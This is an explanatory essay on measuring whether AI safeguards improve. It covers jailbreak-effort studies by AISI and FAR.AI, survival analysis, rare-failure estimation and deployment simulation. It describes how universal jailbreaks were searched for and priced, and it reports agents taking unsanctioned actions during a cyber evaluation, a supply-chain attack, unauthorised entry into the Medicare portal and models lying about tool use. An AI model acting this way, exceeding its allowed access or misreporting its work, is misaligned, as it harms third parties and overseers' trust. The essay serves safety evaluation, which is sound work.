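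AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog listed no second one by late November 2026. The Decoder reported a spring 2026 result from a different domain, in which AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch notes in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that these included requests to the model as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

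The safeguards tested in 2026 may be no weaker than the earlier ones, even though they took six hours to break rather than seven. Cyber requests may be harder to block without also blocking legitimate work, and the testers had more experience by then. Six hours could even be a large improvement if earlier cyber safeguards took only minutes to break. Finding out would require testing an older model on the same requests.

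### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four current flagship models and three others in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

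Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
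|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The difference in attack success between the two models whose safeguards were broken depends on the attacker. Random attacks worked 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, but expert-built attacks worked only 1.7 times as often. A developer that measured its progress with random attacks alone could overstate how much harder its safeguards had become for an expert to break.

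The dollar figure also depends on how the imagined attacker spends money. For Grok in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24, the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

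The full version corrects for near-duplicates, because ten variants of one idea are less of a weakness than ten different ideas. If the attacker tries each attack on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, the estimate for Grok's cyber safeguards is $206. Without the eight-request test, it rises to $954. All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar estimates because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

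The automated judge's errors may have affected the biology results, where the search broke none of the four flagship models. In a check against human labels, the judge missed a third of the successful biological attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The judge may miss fewer successes when an attack is strong, since ten expert-built attacks on the older Grok 4.3 cleared the bar in biology. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini may be weaker in biology than they appear. Missed successes are less likely to explain why the search didn't break Claude and GPT. People checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, confirmed no jailbreaks.

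### When the search finds nothing

The $14,200 figure is a *censored result*. The search ended before it found a universal jailbreak, so the figure is only a lower bound on the effort needed. With no successes, the cost formula would give infinity, so Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three, which allows for up to three expected successes in a search that had none.

FAR.AI's researchers describe the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but their formula bounds the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding by the time they had spent $1,420. The bound also covers only this kind of search. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which the researchers say can be especially effective against the strongest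 safeguards.

Results for GPT-5.5 show how much the testing method matters. AISI broke the model's cyber safeguards in six hours, but about two months later it withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference.

Censoring also makes effort measures saturate. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 2,000 attempts on average for one model and 200,000 for another. A search of 500 attempts would find nothing 78% of the time on the weaker model and almost always on the stronger one. When both searches find nothing, both models would get a score of "more than 500", even though one is a hundred times harder to break.

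The leaderboard has already reached this point for two developers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two unbroken models, were also unbroken, so the search can't show whether either successor is safer. Franco's larger attack study did find a difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. OpenAI also reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If Astra also withstood FAR.AI's search, the leaderboard would give it the same score as Sol.

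Unlike a pass rate, an effort measure has a ceiling that testers can raise by searching for longer. But the lower bound on the effort needed to break a model rises only in proportion to the search, so raising it tenfold takes a search ten times as large.

### What survival analysis can recover

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Leaving those patients out would make the average survival time too short, so survival analysis uses the time each patient was known to have survived. The same methods work for safeguards if testers run several searches per model and record when each one succeeded or stopped.

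Suppose ten teams attack an old model and ten others attack a new one, each for up to 20 hours.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that succeeded | 8 | 3 |
| Average time of the successful searches | 6.25 hours | 10 hours |
| Total time, including failed searches | 90 hours | 170 hours |
| Total time divided by successes | 11 hours | 57 hours |

Counting only the successful searches makes the new model look 1.6 times as hard to break. Including the failed searches, as in the last row, raises the ratio to about five, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 19. This estimate assumes that the chance of success in the next hour stays constant throughout a search. A Kaplan–Meier curve, which plots the share of searches that have not yet succeeded, avoids that assumption but can't extend past the time limit. It would show that 70% of searches on the new model had not succeeded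 after 20 hours, but it couldn't show how long it would take for half to succeed.

If no search succeeds on either model, survival analysis can't rank them. Ten failed searches of 20 hours each give a lower bound of about 67 hours on the average time for both models, however different they are. Survival analysis will also make a model look weaker than it is if testers tend to give up when a search is going badly, because it treats those searches as no harder than the ones that continued.

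Precise estimates take a lot of expert time even without censoring. With the usual significance level and power, detecting a doubling of the average time takes about 65 successful searches across the two models, close to the 70 failures a benchmark needs to detect a halving of a low failure rate. If the average time rose from seven hours to 14, those searches would take nearly 700 expert hours. Detecting a tenfold rise would take only about six successful searches.

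### Separating stronger safeguards from stronger attackers

The time or money needed to break a model can fall even if the model stays the same. Davies, who calls time a "pretty rough metric", says that whenever defenders make progress, attackers also develop more sophisticated systems. Automation further reduces the time and money needed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A dollar measure also depends on what the developer charges. If the developer halves its prices, an attack with the same number of attempts costs half as much.

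The effort needed to break a safeguard can also rise without a general improvement in safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A model may therefore take longer to break because its developer fixed the attacks that testers reported, while other weaknesses remain. FAR.AI shared its full findings with the developers before publication, so their next models may resist its attacks better than they resist new ones.

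As with attack success rates, testers measuring a trend have to test old and new models at about the same time, with the same attack budget, the same tools and equally skilled attackers. Some searches should start with the old model and others with the new one, because practice on one helps with the other. Testers also have to check that the developer hasn't updated the filters around the old model.

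FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, which ran the same attacks on both models about two weeks apart, comes close to this design. The number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains it stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, which tests whether earlier fixes still work, and also used its latest automated attackers, which test how strong the model's safeguards are now. The results from the new attackers show a trend only if OpenAI also runs those attackers against older models.

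### Risks that effort does not measure

The difficulty of breaking one model matters less if attackers can switch to another. When one leading model costs more than $14,200 to break and another costs $58, strengthening the first further does little to stop an attacker who would accept either. Progress across the industry then depends largely on the weakest model that is capable enough to be useful to attackers.

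AISI also cautions that a successful jailbreak doesn't establish harm, since compliance doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak, either because a few answers are enough or because the model answers some malicious requests directly, as AISI has seen. Effort figures, like refusal scores, also need to be reported with an over-refusal rate.

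The most important thing that measures of effort omit is harmful behaviour that nobody provokes. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. In October, it published an investigation into why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. OpenAI's model likewise entered the Medicare portal while researching government spending. In neither case was anyone trying to get past a safeguard, so testers had no attacker's time or spending to measure. A model might resist every jailbreak for a year and still behave this way during an ordinary task.

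## Estimating rare failures in real use

A model may cause serious harm during ordinary work only once in ten million uses. A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including such a failure, but a billion uses would produce about a hundred failures. If safety work halved the rate, detecting the change would take about 470 million prompts per model, by the formula used earlier for benchmarks.

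Some researchers try to estimate the probability of failures they have never observed. Developers have also begun to test new models before release by replaying real conversations. Either approach may give a rough estimate of how often a model fails, but showing that its successor fails less often requires a more precise one.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A benchmark usually records only one answer per prompt. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Two models that refuse every prompt in a test can still have very different elicitation probabilities.

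The researchers measure this probability for a few hundred or a thousand queries. They convert each probability, p, into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of distribution, the highest score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, n:

highest score among n queries ≈ c + d × ln n

The researchers fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the number of queries they expect in real use.

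Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the formula it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5. The worst of a million queries would then produce a harmful answer about 0.3% of the time, compared with about once in a million attempts for the worst query in a test of 1,000. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the first value were 3 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁸, the forecast would drop below 0.1%.

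To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested older Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

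Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. A model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

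The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model's answers or users find new uses for the model. The experiments also covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which of two Claude models, acting as attackers, would find the more effective query on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed more than a hundredfold, accuracy rose to 79%. This was the closest they came to testing whether forecasts can detect an improvement between two versions of a model. If forecasts for successive models are about as accurate, they would miss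 most realistic safety gains. A developer could probably do better by running both versions on the same queries, which would cancel some of the error.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes thousands of answers to one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, a judge model labelled the answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, it had labelled at least one answer harmful for 74%. The models' ranking also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

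Judge errors might explain part of the increase, because even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 answers. But false alarms must have been very rare for at least one model, Olmo-3-7B, since the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They first make a less safe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes it refuse less often. They then sample answers from this version and give each harmful answer a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimate is

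estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models assign to the answer.

Suppose the unsafe version writes ten answers, and the four harmful ones have weights of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004. Those weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the ten answers gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A tester would have to sample about 10,000 answers from the original model to see one failure on average.

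A single answer can distort the estimate. If the last weight were 0.04 instead of 0.0004, the estimate would be about 40 times as high. The researchers reduce this risk by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. For example, they can have the unsafe version write only the first few words of an answer and let the original model finish it. An estimate that is too low is harder to notice. This happens when the original model sometimes causes a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never causes, because a typical sample will then contain no examples of it.

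In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests for which brute force had found no harmful answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. One of their estimates is about five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any practical number of ordinary samples.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Phi-4, one of the five models, had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when given a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, the chance was 19%. A comparison of two models on one wording could therefore favour either of them by luck. Angell and colleagues had more success with many wordings. They closely predicted the worst case among 70% of their reworded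 requests using estimates for the other 30%.

The study compared models from different developers rather than successive versions of one model, so nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a safety gain. Still, it looks better suited to the task than extrapolation. If the failure rate on a request fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, about a thousand weighted samples from each version might be enough to detect the drop. The developer would need a separate unsafe version of each model, and a difference in how closely the unsafe versions matched the originals could look like a difference in safety. Outside testers can use the method only on models whose weights they have. The study also did not test it on reasoning models or multi-turn conversations.

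### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Multilevel splitting* is an older technique that treats a very rare event as a series of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. A program starts with, say, 1,000 random cases and discards the half with the lowest scores. It replaces them with copies of the other half, then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that would take a case back below the cutoff. The next round repeats this with a higher cutoff. The probability of failure is

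P(failure) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2 from level 1) × … × P(failure from the last level)

If half of the cases survive each of 30 rounds, the estimate is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The program produces this estimate with 30 rounds of 1,000 cases instead of billions of random tests.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapt this to language models. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they change the model's internal activity just before it outputs the next word. They count it as a "failure" when the model outputs one particular rare word or word fragment, and the score measures how close the model is to doing so. They use tiny models with one, two or four layers, which lets them check their estimates against probabilities that other researchers obtained by running more than four billion random inputs.

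Earlier methods that search for a text to trigger the event often found none, so they estimated zero. Quadratic logit decomposition, another earlier method, avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some of its estimates were far too low. The program draws new cases from a statistical approximation of the model's activity, so its estimates are wrong where that approximation is inaccurate.

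Parulekar and Liu also needed a way to grade these methods. A standard penalty for inaccurate estimates becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, which makes comparison impossible. They propose

penalty = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

where q is the true probability and p the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With α at 2 and ε at a thousandth of the true probability, an estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. One that is ten times too low gets 6.6, and an estimate of zero gets 993. With α at 1.5, guessing too high and too low cost about the same. When they average over several events, the researchers also weight each penalty so that equal relative errors count about equally.

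The best method depends on the choice of α. With α at 1.5, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition did best with α at 2, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may well prefer an estimate that errs on the high side, but such an estimate can hide progress. Suppose the true failure rate falls from one in a million for one model to one in 100 million for its successor, and the method overestimates the first rate by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 20. The hundredfold gain then looks like a tenfold one. A method that returns zero for both models would show no gain.

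Splitting is further from practical use than the other methods. The study estimated separate rates for models of different sizes and did not try to measure a safety improvement. It is also unclear what score would show that an agent is getting closer to a failure such as falsifying a laboratory result.

### Replaying real conversations

Even a precise estimate is of limited use if the test queries don't resemble what people ask. When OpenAI's older tests became saturated, it added harder ones called Production Benchmarks. These use real conversations, but only ones on which its models did badly. They leave room to measure progress, but OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that their error rates do not represent average traffic, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. Tests taken from one kind of use also may not suit another. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,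 a coding model, OpenAI said it did not think such chat tests reflected the model's real-world risk.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses a random sample of conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Judge models label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate in real use. After release, the same judges label a sample of the model's real replies to check the forecast.

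Replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests. When asked to classify records of its own work, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 99% of conventional tests as evaluations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and any use through its API or its coding tool, Codex. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary chat much better than the work of agents, where OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

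The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
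| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a large improvement in the first row and a large deterioration in the second. In the last two rows it predicted large improvements, but both behaviours became more common. Deployment simulation can therefore detect real changes between successive models, but a developer that relied on it alone would sometimes report improvements that had not happened.

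Over three releases, 13 of the measured changes in disallowed content were at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the tests built from difficult conversations correctly predicted seven. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, however, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, puts more weight on the median error, which was a factor of 1.5. An error of that size could easily hide a 20% fall in the failure rate, but not a tenfold fall.

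Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference in the results had to come from the simulation or from chance. A simulation that matched the product perfectly would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a faulty simulation more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model.

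The study also found that, for a typical category, the failure rate in real traffic varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. A developer that compared a bad week under the old model with a good week under the new one could easily mistake ordinary variation for a safety gain. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids that problem.

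A good match between forecast and reality doesn't show that the labels are right, because the same judges labelled the data for both. If they missed half of all lies before and after release, the forecast could still look perfect. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the judges also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may reveal less in future models.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change things in the outside world. OpenAI tested about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, with another model imitating the tools' responses. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and a database of earlier tool responses. A third model, used to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. In these simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so the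 method gave OpenAI a warning before release.

Outsiders can make similar forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

These methods can't measure the rarest failures. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for that choice, much as importance sampling does with answers, but they haven't tried it yet.

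### How much testing proves a system safe?

Engineers in other fields have worked out the limits of testing alone. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

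Showing an improvement takes even longer. If a new version of the software halved the death rate, detecting the difference would take about 4.3 billion miles with each version, according to the same formula used for benchmarks. The company would have replaced both versions long before the test ended.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied an even stricter requirement in 1993. Regulators may expect a critical aircraft system to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing one system for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. They also showed how little a clean record proves when there is no other evidence. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has this chance of getting through another s hours:

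P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A system that has run without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again without one. A model that has handled a million conversations without a catastrophe would have a 50% chance of handling the next million safely, but only about a 0.1% chance of handling the next billion safely. These figures rest on a pessimistic starting assumption, and good evidence from other sources would raise them. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any evidence then available could establish such extreme reliability for complex software.

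### Combining tests with other evidence

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation often deal with this problem by requiring a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A safety case includes a safety objective, the conditions under which the argument holds, the argument, and the evidence for each step. The developer normally writes it, and someone else reviews it before the decision to release the system.

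In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer instead argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause one, and supports this with capability tests, expert opinion and reports from outside red-teamers. If the model can't cause such an event, the developer doesn't need to test millions of prompts to see whether it would.

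A safety case can also combine several safeguards. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer gets past both in one request in a million, and the developer can establish this without testing the combined system on millions of requests. But the same trick may work against both. If the filter misses half of the model's dangerous answers, the combined rate is one in 20,000, and a safety case that assumed independence would understate it by a factor of 50. The developer can check for this by running the filter on the model's actual failures.

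Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but it can't replace tests of a safety case's assumptions. For example, OpenAI expected the research model to use published statistics, but the model entered Australia's Medicare portal. A safety case that assumed the model would stay within its intended use would have failed, even if the rest of the argument was sound.

Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Their best argument for safety cases is that a reviewer can find a weak step more easily in an explicit argument than in a collection of test results.

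Safety cases are less useful for measuring progress. A safety case is an argument that a system stays below a set limit, so two models can both pass even if one is a hundred times safer. An argument that a model lacks the ability to cause harm also gets weaker as models become more capable, even if they fail less often. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.
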